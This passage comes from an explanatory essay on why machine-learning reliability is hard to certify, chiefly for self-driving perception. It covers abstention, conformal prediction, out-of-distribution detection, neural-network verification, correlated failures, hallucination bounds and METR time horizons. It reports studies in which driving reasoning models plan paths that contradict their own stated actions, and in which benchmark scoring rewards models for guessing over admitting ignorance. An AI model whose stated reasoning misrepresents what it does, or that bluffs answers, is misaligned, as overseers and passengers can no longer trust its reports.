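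A safety case still leaves uncertainty. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that engineers can rarely be certain of a claim about safety or reliability, and that expert judgement will probably always play a part. An expert's doubt about a claim can easily matter more than the failure rate claimed. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that a system fails less than once in a million trips. If the expert is wrong, the system could in the worst case fail on every trip, so the chance of a failure on the next trip could be as high as about 1 percent. To support a claim of one failure in a million trips, the expert's doubt would also have to be about one in a million.

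ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", is the car standard that deals most directly with recognition errors. It covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. The crash near Williston is an example, since NHTSA concluded that the emergency braking had worked as intended. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor.

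ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. According to Abrecht and colleagues, developers must validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, so the standard does not require zero risk. Developers cannot list scenarios they don't know about, but if most of the hazards they find in testing are still new to them, as in Koopman's example of a car with 100,000 possible surprises, they have little basis for calling the remaining risk acceptable.

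ISO 21448 also requires companies to monitor their cars after release, to check whether the estimate was right and to find risks that appear as the surroundings change. Kalra and Paddock likewise recommended pilot studies, with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. The cars' record in service will be the first direct measurement of how often the rarest failures happen.

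## Can abstention, proof or backup systems close the gap?

Since testing cannot show that a classifier never fails, engineers also try to keep its errors from doing harm. They can let the model decline doubtful cases, prove that it behaves correctly over a range of inputs, or add a second system that catches its errors. The mathematics behind all three is sound, but its assumptions only partly hold for a car on a public road.

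### Chow's rule

A model that abstains returns "don't know" instead of a label. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and abstaining costs a smaller amount c, such as the time a radiologist needs to read a scan herself. If the most probable label is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. The model should therefore answer only if 1 − p is at most c, which means

p ≥ 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, which the engineer C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. No other rule has a lower average loss if the probabilities are correct.

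The calibrated model from the earlier example labelled 6,000 pictures at 99.9 percent confidence, 3,000 at 99 percent and 1,000 at 90 percent. Requiring higher confidence before it answers reduces both its errors and its coverage, the share of pictures it answers.

| Confidence needed to answer | Coverage | Expected errors | Error rate among answers | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
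| None | 100% | 136 | 1.36% | 0 |
| 95% | 90% | 36 | 0.4% | 900 |
| 99.5% | 60% | 6 | 0.1% | 3,870 |
| 99.95% | 0% | 0 | None given | 9,864 |

If the penalty for abstaining is a twentieth of the penalty for an error, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 95 percent. The total penalty is then 36 + 1,000 × 0.05 = 86, compared with 136 for answering everything and 206 for a threshold of 99.5 percent. This model makes no errors only if it abstains on every picture. A model could do better if it were never wrong on some group of pictures and its confidence could be used to identify that group.

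Abstention fails when the model is confidently wrong. If it labels an overturned truck "other" at 99.9 percent confidence, any threshold low enough to accept its labels for ordinary trucks will accept this one too. According to Corbière's doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), modern networks tend to give overconfident answers in unfamiliar situations instead of abstaining.

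Corbière proposes a different score for deciding when to abstain, the probability that the model assigns to the right label. Suppose that, for a picture of a truck, a model assigns 60 percent to "other" and 35 percent to "truck". It would answer "other" with 60 percent confidence, but its score would be only 35 percent. A score above 50 percent would guarantee a right answer, because no other label could then have a higher probability. Nobody knows the right label when the model is in use, so Corbière trains a second network to estimate the score. He reports that it flags errors better than established measures. But the second network also learns from examples, so an overturned truck may mislead it too.

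### Conformal prediction

A model can also give a set of labels instead of one. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, chooses these sets so that they contain the right label at a guaranteed rate. It works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one.

Suppose a team accepts an error level α of 1 percent, so that at most 1 percent of the sets may miss the right label. It takes n = 999 labelled pictures that the model was not trained on, called the calibration set. For each picture it computes a score, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label, so a high score means that the model did badly. The team sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks the one at position

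k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

which is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. Suppose the 990th score is 0.85. For every new picture, the system returns all labels whose own score would be 0.85 or less, which are those with a probability of at least 15 percent. The clear truck at 97.2 percent gets the set {truck}. If the model gives the grey shape in the fog 70 percent for "truck" and 30 for "car", the set is {truck, car}, and the car can prepare for either.

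The guarantee holds because, if the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 99 percent chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the set contains the right label. This is true even if the model is inaccurate, but a bad model produces larger, less useful sets.

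The same argument limits how small the error level can be. The calculation needs a score at position k, and there are only n scores. So k can be at most n, which requires

α ≥ 1/(n + 1).

With 999 pictures, the lowest error level the team can promise with useful sets is 0.1 percent. For anything lower, k would be 1,000, but there are only 999 scores, so the system has to return all five labels. That set can't be wrong, but it gives the car no information. To promise one error in a million with useful sets, the team would need 999,999 calibration pictures, so conformal prediction has much the same limitation as the rule of three.

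The 99 percent is also an average over cases. Suppose 1 percent of pictures show pedestrians at night. If the sets miss the right label on all of those pictures and no others, they still contain the right label 99 percent of the time. The team could calibrate separately for pedestrians at night, but it would need enough labelled examples of them. With nine examples, the lowest possible error level is 10 percent. Statisticians have proved that no method can give a useful guarantee for each individual input without further assumptions about the data.

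The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 999 pictures and a target of 1 percent, a single calibration set will usually give a true error rate between about 0.5 and 1.7 percent. If the team calibrates in Arizona and the car drives in Norway, a new picture's score is not equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

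Neither method helps much if the model is confidently wrong about a kind of object that was not in its training data. Out-of-distribution detectors are supposed to detect such objects. Most score how familiar an input is and flag it if the score is too low. They have to learn what counts as familiar from familiar examples alone, because nobody can collect examples of everything the team has not thought of.

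In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examine when a model can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if some training method gets ever closer to the best available classifier as the number of familiar examples grows, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. They prove that no method can do this in every situation, unless the available classifiers are so limited that there is nothing to choose between.

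Unfamiliar objects are hard to detect when they can look the same as familiar ones. Suppose the training data includes trucks in fog but no hay wagons, and both produce the same grey shape. In one region, 90 percent of these shapes are trucks, so the best policy is to accept them as familiar. In another, 90 percent are hay wagons, so the best policy is to flag them. The training data contains only the trucks, so it is identical in both regions. A method trained on it will do the same thing in both and be wrong in one of them, even if more photographs of trucks are added.

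Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be impossible even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never look alike. Their theorem for this case has three conditions:

- The classifiers that training can produce have limited flexibility (in technical terms, a finite VC dimension).
- For every input, at least one of those classifiers would flag it.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a classifier can accept as familiar.

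In ordinary classification, limited flexibility normally guarantees that a model can learn from enough data, but that guarantee fails here because the model has to draw a boundary from examples on only one side of it.

For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable in this setting exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet that condition, since a small colour image can take at most 256^150,528 forms. But this is of little practical help to an engineer, because a program could satisfy the definition by accepting the exact pictures in its training set and flagging all others. In the worst case, it would keep flagging ordinary trucks until its training set included a large share of all possible pictures.

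The theorems cover the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic and say detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that detection becomes possible in several of the cases that negative results had ruled out, if the amount of data needed may differ from one problem to the next. But an engineer who doesn't know which problem she faces can't tell when she has enough data.

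Fang and colleagues also find that a model can learn to detect unfamiliar pictures when they clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. This fits the experiment by Hein and colleagues, whose specially trained network lost confidence on house numbers but not on photographs of other everyday objects. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a single detector to work everywhere.

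### Why a car cannot simply decline

If a model that reads medical scans abstains, the patient waits for a doctor, but a car whose model abstains at 100 km/h is still moving at 28 metres per second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 55 metres and four seconds to stop. It still has to steer during those four seconds, so at 30 frames a second the model has to interpret about 120 more pictures, probably of the same object.

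The model can decline to give a label, but the car always has to do something. In Chow's rule, the penalty for abstaining becomes the penalty for whatever the car does instead, and this changes from moment to moment. Slowing down from 20 km/h on an empty street is almost harmless. Braking hard on a motorway with a truck close behind could cause the crash it was meant to prevent. A stationary car in a motorway lane is also a hazard.

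Human help often comes too late. The driver of a Level 3 car needs time to look up and understand the situation. Remote staff can advise a robotaxi that has stopped, but they can hardly take over within four seconds.

Abstaining on scattered single frames is less of a problem, because the tracking software can fill the gaps. It is harder to handle an object whose classification stays uncertain for several seconds, but the car can slow down gently as soon as the uncertainty appears, which gives it more time and a closer view. Waymo's June 2026 fix for construction zones similarly slowed the car whenever the software detected that it might be in one.

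Another option is to learn which conditions make the model unreliable and abstain before the trip begins. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that groups recorded driving by conditions such as weather, type of road, time of day and image contrast. It then measures how often the model errs in each group and adds a margin for sampling error. If the model errs on 25 of 2,500 pictures of city streets on clear days, the measured rate is 1 percent and the 95 percent margin is about 0.4 points. The manufacturer could approve the car for conditions in which the error rate plus the margin is low enough. The monitor also runs while the car drives, to detect conditions in which the model can't be trusted.

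Salvi and colleagues judge monitors by safety, the absence of hazardous situations, and by availability, the ability to complete the trip. These goals can conflict, since a car that never leaves the garage is safe but completes no trips. On the driving data they used, their monitor improved safety more than existing monitors while maintaining availability. But they note that the monitor itself is often less than 100 percent accurate, so it can approve conditions it should reject.

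### What a proof establishes

A trained neural network is a fixed formula, so mathematicians can prove things about it. This is called formal verification. Unlike a test, which checks one input at a time, a proof can cover infinitely many inputs.

Suppose a tiny network takes one number x between −1 and 1. It has two ReLU units, which output x and −x with negative values replaced by zero, and it adds their outputs. An engineer wants to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so bounding them separately shows only that the sum is at most 2. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs zero, and if x is between −1 and 0, the first unit does. The sum is at most 1 in both cases, and together they cover every possible x, so the claim is proved.

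Larger networks need many more splits. Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them could have up to 2^300 combinations to check. Verifiers avoid most of this work by calculating bounds that rule out many combinations at once, and they split only where the bounds are too loose. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that tools of this kind, running on graphics processors, again performed best.

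One of the competition's tests uses the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLU units and only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Engineers have written ten properties that the advice should satisfy. For example, a network should not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, which makes 186 claims to check.

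In early work, some of these checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 claims within a limit of about two minutes per claim. They proved 139 and disproved each of the other 47 by finding an input on which the network breaks the rule.

For the 139 proved claims, the engineers have reached 100 percent. In each case, the network satisfies the rule on every input the rule covers, including inputs nobody has tested, which no amount of flying could establish. But the proofs apply only to the rules as written. They do not show that the ten rules cover everything dangerous, or that the aircraft's sensors measure the other aircraft's position correctly.

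### Adversarial examples and nearby pictures

Proofs about image classifiers most often show that small changes to a picture don't change its label. Researchers started to worry about this after discovering adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered to make a model fail, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. The stickers on stop signs mentioned earlier are a more visible kind.

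Tiny changes to a picture can have a large effect because it contains so many numbers. Suppose the logit for "truck" is 5 higher than the one for "car", and each of the picture's 150,528 colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, affects this gap with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one value by 1/255 moves the gap by only 0.00004. But if an attacker changes every value by that amount in the harmful direction, the gap shrinks by 5.9 and the label switches to "car". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move the gap by about 0.015. A model can therefore classify photos with ordinary camera noise correctly and still fail against an attacker.

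Real networks are not this simple, but an attacker can find the harmful directions with the same calculation that the training algorithm uses. Training adjusts the weights to raise the right label's score, while the attacker adjusts the picture to raise a wrong label's score. If this search fails, it may have missed an adversarial example. A proof rules this out by covering every picture within a given distance of the original. A small CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and if each may move by up to two steps either way, the proof must cover up to 5^3,072 pictures, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

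Ladner and colleagues list results for networks trained to make such proofs easier. Each result covers 10,000 test pictures, and the strongest verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per picture.

| Test pictures and network | Largest change per colour value | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Proved right on all nearby pictures | No verdict in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard network | 2 steps of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
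| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2 steps of 255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard network | 8 steps of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard network | 1 step of 255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Making these proofs possible lowers the networks' accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 labels about 97 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while the network trained to withstand changes of eight steps labels 57 percent correctly. For most uses, the lost accuracy would outweigh the added protection, since far more pictures are ordinary than adversarial.

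Networks trained without regard for proofs can do badly in verification. The competition included three small networks that recognise traffic signs, two with about 95 or 96 percent accuracy on German signs. Researchers picked three pictures for each network and five sizes of change, which gave 45 claims that a network's answer would stay the same. The best tool proved none of them and found adversarial examples for 36. Nine pictures are a small sample, and some of the changes were fairly large, but high accuracy clearly did not make these networks robust.

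### How large a network can be

The networks in the competition range from a few thousand weights or fewer to 138 million. The winning tool proved all 18 claims about the largest, a 2014 image classifier called VGG-16, but some of those claims allowed changes to only a single pixel. Network size alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a claim is to prove, because the type of network and the range of inputs also matter.

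Vision Transformers are harder to verify. The two in the competition have only about 70,000 weights each and are about 60 percent accurate on CIFAR-10. The winning tool proved 123 of 200 claims about them. Another tool reported proofs of all 200, but that result needs checking because the test's designers warn that the test may not expose false proofs.

The competition also included a program closer to what a car needs, a cut-down version of YOLO, which finds objects in pictures. The best tool proved 66 of 72 claims that the program would still find an object after small changes to the picture. The pictures were 52 pixels wide, far smaller than those from a car's camera.

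Verifiers are programs and can contain bugs. Several tools in the competition gave answers that the organisers judged incorrect. Proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the boundary between two labels can change depending on the software that runs the network. The organisers' long-term goal is for each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

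### Nobody can write down "pedestrian" in pixels

The main problem with proving that a camera model is reliable is stating mathematically what has to be proved, and faster tools would not solve it. The ACAS Xu inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer can write "another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching" as a few inequalities. A camera's inputs are colour values. To prove that a model labels every pedestrian correctly, somebody would first have to write a formula that is true of every picture of a pedestrian and false of every other picture. That formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian classifier, so the neural network would be unnecessary.

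Proofs about nearby pictures avoid the problem by starting from a picture that a person has already labelled, so they apply only to that picture and its close neighbours. They don't cover the pictures the camera will take in future. A proof about an upright truck doesn't cover an overturned one, because the two pictures differ by far more than two steps per colour value. If the person's label was wrong, the proof shows that the model gives the same wrong label to every picture it covers.

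Some researchers try to express more meaningful changes. One test in the competition covers small movements of a camera inside a room. Four tools proved 93 of its 100 claims, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, while a car at 100 km/h moves nearly a metre between camera frames.

Another test uses a second network that generates pictures of a car at a chosen distance, with four more numbers controlling the surroundings. The verifier treats the two networks as one and checks whether the estimated distance stays close to the chosen one, so an engineer can write the claim in terms of distance instead of pixels. The best tools proved 8 of 21 such claims and disproved 12. But these proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, so they leave out a pickup being towed backwards if the generator can't produce one.

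Engineers can still prove useful things about other parts of the car. For example, they could prove that the planning software always brakes when the perception software reports something solid within stopping distance. The proof would be useful only if that report were right, which is a good reason to have more than one source for it.

### Two detectors

Suppose a car has two detectors, and each misses one pedestrian in 10,000. The car brakes if either detects someone. If their misses are independent, both fail together on one pedestrian in

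10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million.

Suppose that 1 percent of each detector's misses have a shared cause that always defeats both, such as heavy spray from a truck. Both detectors then miss 0.01 × 1/10,000 of pedestrians, or one in a million, because of that cause. Independent misses add almost nothing to this, so the pair fails about 100 times as often as in the simple calculation. If the car meets 100 pedestrians an hour, the expected time between joint misses falls from a million hours to about 10,000. A third detector that the spray also defeats would barely improve this figure.

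Detectors can fail together even if nothing links them directly, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 is hard to see, and each detector independently misses 10 percent of those and none of the others. Each detector then misses one pedestrian in 10,000 overall. Both miss the same pedestrian in 1 percent of the hard cases, or one pedestrian in 100,000 overall, so the pair is only ten times better than a single detector.

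Braking when either detector reports an obstacle also doubles the number of false alarms, if they rarely coincide. The Tesla that crashed near Williston instead braked only when both its camera and radar reported an obstacle.

### Programs that fail together

N-version programming is a software engineering method that long predates deep learning. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and outputs the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

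Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Ganssle, who writes about software for embedded computers, reports that each version then went through a million tests. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the individual versions as extremely reliable. Yet two or more of them failed on the same input far more often than they would have by chance. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that failures were independent at the 99 percent confidence level.

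Knight and Leveson limited this conclusion to the particular problem in their experiment, but supporters of N-version programming attacked the work anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accuse some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about it. One experiment can't show how strongly failures are correlated in general, but it does show that separate teams don't guarantee independent failures. Anyone who multiplies failure probabilities therefore needs evidence that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability required in aviation, experiments cannot supply that evidence and expert opinion is too weak to replace it.

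The programmers could make the same mistakes without copying from each other. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the joint failures to similar designs, similar habits of reasoning, and ambiguities in the specification that people read the same way. However, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, who found that several versions may be usefully more reliable than one even when their failures are not independent.

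### Models that share errors

Machine learning models have even more in common than programmers do, because many learn from the same data. If two image classifiers train on ImageNet, their training data has the same wrong labels and lacks the same rare objects.

The largest measurements so far come from language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the figure for 349 models was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

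Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those similarities. This could make it harder to build a reliable system by combining several good models, because the most accurate ones may also be the least independent.

Kim and colleagues measure how often two models make the same mistake when both fail. The safety of a car with a backup detector depends more on how often both detectors fail at all, because missing a pedestrian is dangerous whatever they report instead. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests something closer to this by having 15 models vote on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. If 15 models were each right only 75 percent of the time but erred independently,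 their majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. But that answer could not be identified by voting, because models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. These were language models answering exam questions, so the percentages don't apply to detectors in a car. The results still show that using several separately trained models is not enough to make their errors independent.

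### Making backups differ

Engineers can reduce shared causes of failure by making the backup as different as possible from the main system. Darkness can make two cameras fail at once, but it hardly affects lidar, which supplies its own light. A backup can also do a simpler job. It might brake whenever the lidar measures something solid in the car's path, without identifying the object, so a misidentified object would not affect it. Steam or a drifting plastic bag might then make the car brake unnecessarily, and dense fog could still make both systems fail.

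Different sensors are less useful if all their data passes through the same software. The Uber car in Tempe had lidar, radar and cameras, but its software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Another sensor could not have prevented this. Volvo's emergency braking was a separate system with its own radar, but Uber had switched it off.

A team also has to measure how often its two detectors fail together. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of one joint miss in 100 million pedestrians would take 300 million independent encounters with no joint misses. Disagreements are much easier to collect. In the example with 1 percent shared causes, exactly one detector misses a pedestrian about once in 5,000 encounters, so a fleet would soon record thousands of them. Engineers can use these cases to improve whichever detector failed, and the car can slow down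 whenever the two disagree. But when both detectors miss the same pedestrian, they don't disagree, so this method neither records the miss nor slows the car.

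## Do larger, general-purpose models escape the problem?

A backup detector is less useful when it shares the main detector's blind spots, many of which come from the training data. A model trained on far more varied data might have fewer. General-purpose models train on huge amounts of text and pictures from the web, including many pictures of horse-drawn carts and overturned trucks, which test cars may never have filmed. Many of these models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. Recent tests suggest that this removes some errors on rare cases, but others remain, sometimes in a different part of the system.

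### Driving models that reason in words

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, can describe or reason about them in words, and outputs a path for the car. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls such models "particularly promising for rare, ambiguous, and long-tailed driving scenarios".

The measured gains are more modest. *BLUE* (2026) presents a driving model of this kind and tests it on Fail2Drive, a simulator benchmark with rare events such as animals crossing and fully blocked roads. The model succeeded in 59 percent of the unfamiliar scenarios, compared with 55 percent for SimLingo, the model it was built from. A hand-written program, given simulator data that a camera cannot provide, succeeded in 95 percent, so nearly all the scenarios were drivable. The comparison doesn't show whether the better data or the hand-written rules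 made the difference.

For a larger test in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected real recordings of 1,000 unusual scenarios over two years, including road closures, accidents, construction zones and bad weather. Each model received an instruction, such as to overtake a truck, and planned a path. A path like the expert driver's scored 10, the right path at the wrong speed scored 7, a reasonable path that ignored the instruction scored 4, leaving the road scored 1 and a crash scored 0. Uncomfortable driving lowered the score by up to two points.

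The models also had to state what they were going to do. The researchers compared these stated actions with the planned path, then tested what would happen if a simple program carried out the stated actions instead.

| Model | Type | Average score | Path matched all stated actions | Score if stated actions were carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving, with reasoning | 5.06 | 14% | 4.69 |
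| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Robotics, with reasoning | 4.40 | 44% | 4.55 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General-purpose | 4.18 | 33% | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General-purpose | 4.05 | 39% | 4.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General-purpose | 3.57 | 30% | 3.89 |
| DMAD | Driving, no reasoning | 3.52 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| AutoVLA | Driving, with reasoning | 3.13 | 29% | 3.90 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cope better with rare scenarios. Most of the reasoning models they tested did, but AutoVLA scored below DMAD. Even the best average score was about half the maximum.

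In one example, a model reasoned that the right side of the lane was closed and the car should slow down and steer slightly left, but the path it planned went straight ahead at the same speed. Across the ten reasoning models, the planned path left out at least one stated action in 50 to 97 percent of scenarios. When the stated action and the path differed, the stated action usually scored higher, so eight of the ten models would have done better if a simple program had carried out their stated actions. For those eight, reasoning in words seems to have moved part of the problem from deciding what to do to doing it. Waymo's cars had a similar problem when they recognised a stopped school bus and drove on anyway.

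The two exceptions were Alpamayo 2 and its predecessor, which had the highest scores. Their paths were better than their stated actions, and Alpamayo 2 scored slightly higher (5.10) when its path planner could not use the written reasoning. That reasoning therefore can't be the reason for its lead. A passenger who read it would also learn little about what the car was about to do.

These scores are not crash rates. Other road users in the recordings could not react to the planned path, and the scores had a correlation of only 0.59 with those from a full simulation. Wagner and colleagues say the typical path was safe but did not follow the instruction.

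### Facts that appear only once

Language models have their own long tail, made up of facts that few documents mention. In 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who was one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that some models must hallucinate at a certain rate. The result is about base models, which have been trained to imitate a large body of text but not trained further to be helpful or truthful.

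Suppose 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear there only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20 percent of new birthday statements would then be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A base model that imitates the text well will also produce such statements about 20 percent of the time. It cannot work out these dates, so nearly all of them will be wrong.

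The model could avoid this by repeating only birthdays from its training text. But those birthdays would then make up all of its birthday statements, compared with only 80 percent in real text. Kalai and Vempala count this mismatch as miscalibration. They measure calibration by comparing how often a model produces statements with how often they occur in real text, whereas a classifier's calibration compares its confidence with how often it is right.

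Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples and δ is the miscalibration. With s = 20 percent and N = 100 million, the two middle terms are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18 percent. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about s, so the bound is nearly exact here. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8 percent because the correction for chance is larger.

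The proof depends on several conditions:

- The training examples are random draws from the same source as later questions, and none of them is false. (Kalai and colleagues expect real training text, which contains errors, to make matters worse.)
- The facts are arbitrary, so no rule connects one person's birthday with another's.
- There are many more possible wrong answers than right ones.
- The model is close to calibrated.

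The 2023 version also requires that no unseen fact be far more probable than the others. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 bound makes errors unavoidable only if the unseen share exceeds the correction terms.

A larger network does not change s, so size alone can't remove these errors from a calibrated base model. More text helps only if it repeats the rare facts or adds the missing ones. The theorem doesn't cover errors on facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published papers, or on facts that follow a rule, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make those errors.

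Reasoning can remove errors of the last kind. When asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. However, a model cannot work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning, so it has to look the date up or decline to answer.

### Why a model may decline but often guesses

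Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a program that answers questions using a database of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would decline to answer most questions.

Declining to answer gets around the theorem by raising δ. Suppose the text a model imitates always gives a date, but the model gives the right birthday for everyone in its training data and says "I don't know" for everyone else. On the 20 percent of questions about unfamiliar people, its answers never match the text. δ is therefore about 20 percent, which cancels s, so the theorem no longer requires any errors.

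Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring keeps later training from removing more of the guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, and developers tune their models to do well on these tests.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 90 percent, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and declining scores 0. A model that is 80 percent sure should then decline, because answering would score 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average. This is Chow's rule on a different scale, and it also fails when a model is confidently wrong.

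### How errors add up over long tasks

General-purpose models increasingly work as agents, which carry out a series of steps such as searching files, writing code and running it. If every step has to be right and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is p^n. At 99 percent per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. A 90 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps requires an error rate of about one in 9,500 steps.

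This calculation is too pessimistic if the agent can notice and fix its mistakes. If it fixes nine out of ten, the effective error rate in the first example falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 90 percent.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures success on whole tasks instead of single steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its best-known measure, the 50 percent time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Human time is used as a measure of a task's difficulty, and a model usually finishes much faster than a person. The paper found that the horizon had doubled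 about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In January, METR (2026) had explained that its task set contained relatively few tasks the latest models could not do.

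A 50 percent success rate would be useless for most machines. METR also reports horizons at 80 percent success, which are shorter. Suppose a model's horizon is 10 hours at 50 percent success and 2 hours at 80 percent. If the same type of curve held at higher success rates, the horizon would be about 47 minutes at 90 percent and 3 minutes at 99 percent.

METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. It says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in 50 were impossible because of a mistake in its instructions, even a perfect model could not reach 99 percent. The 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown in similar ways, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

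The curve's shape is also in doubt. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than those taking 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. My hypothetical 3-minute figure falls between 2 and 30 minutes, so it could be far off.

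In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would change the doubling time by less than 10 percent.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check, and METR found that models did worse on messier tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

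In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. He reports that the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, though this is only a few months of data from one company.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

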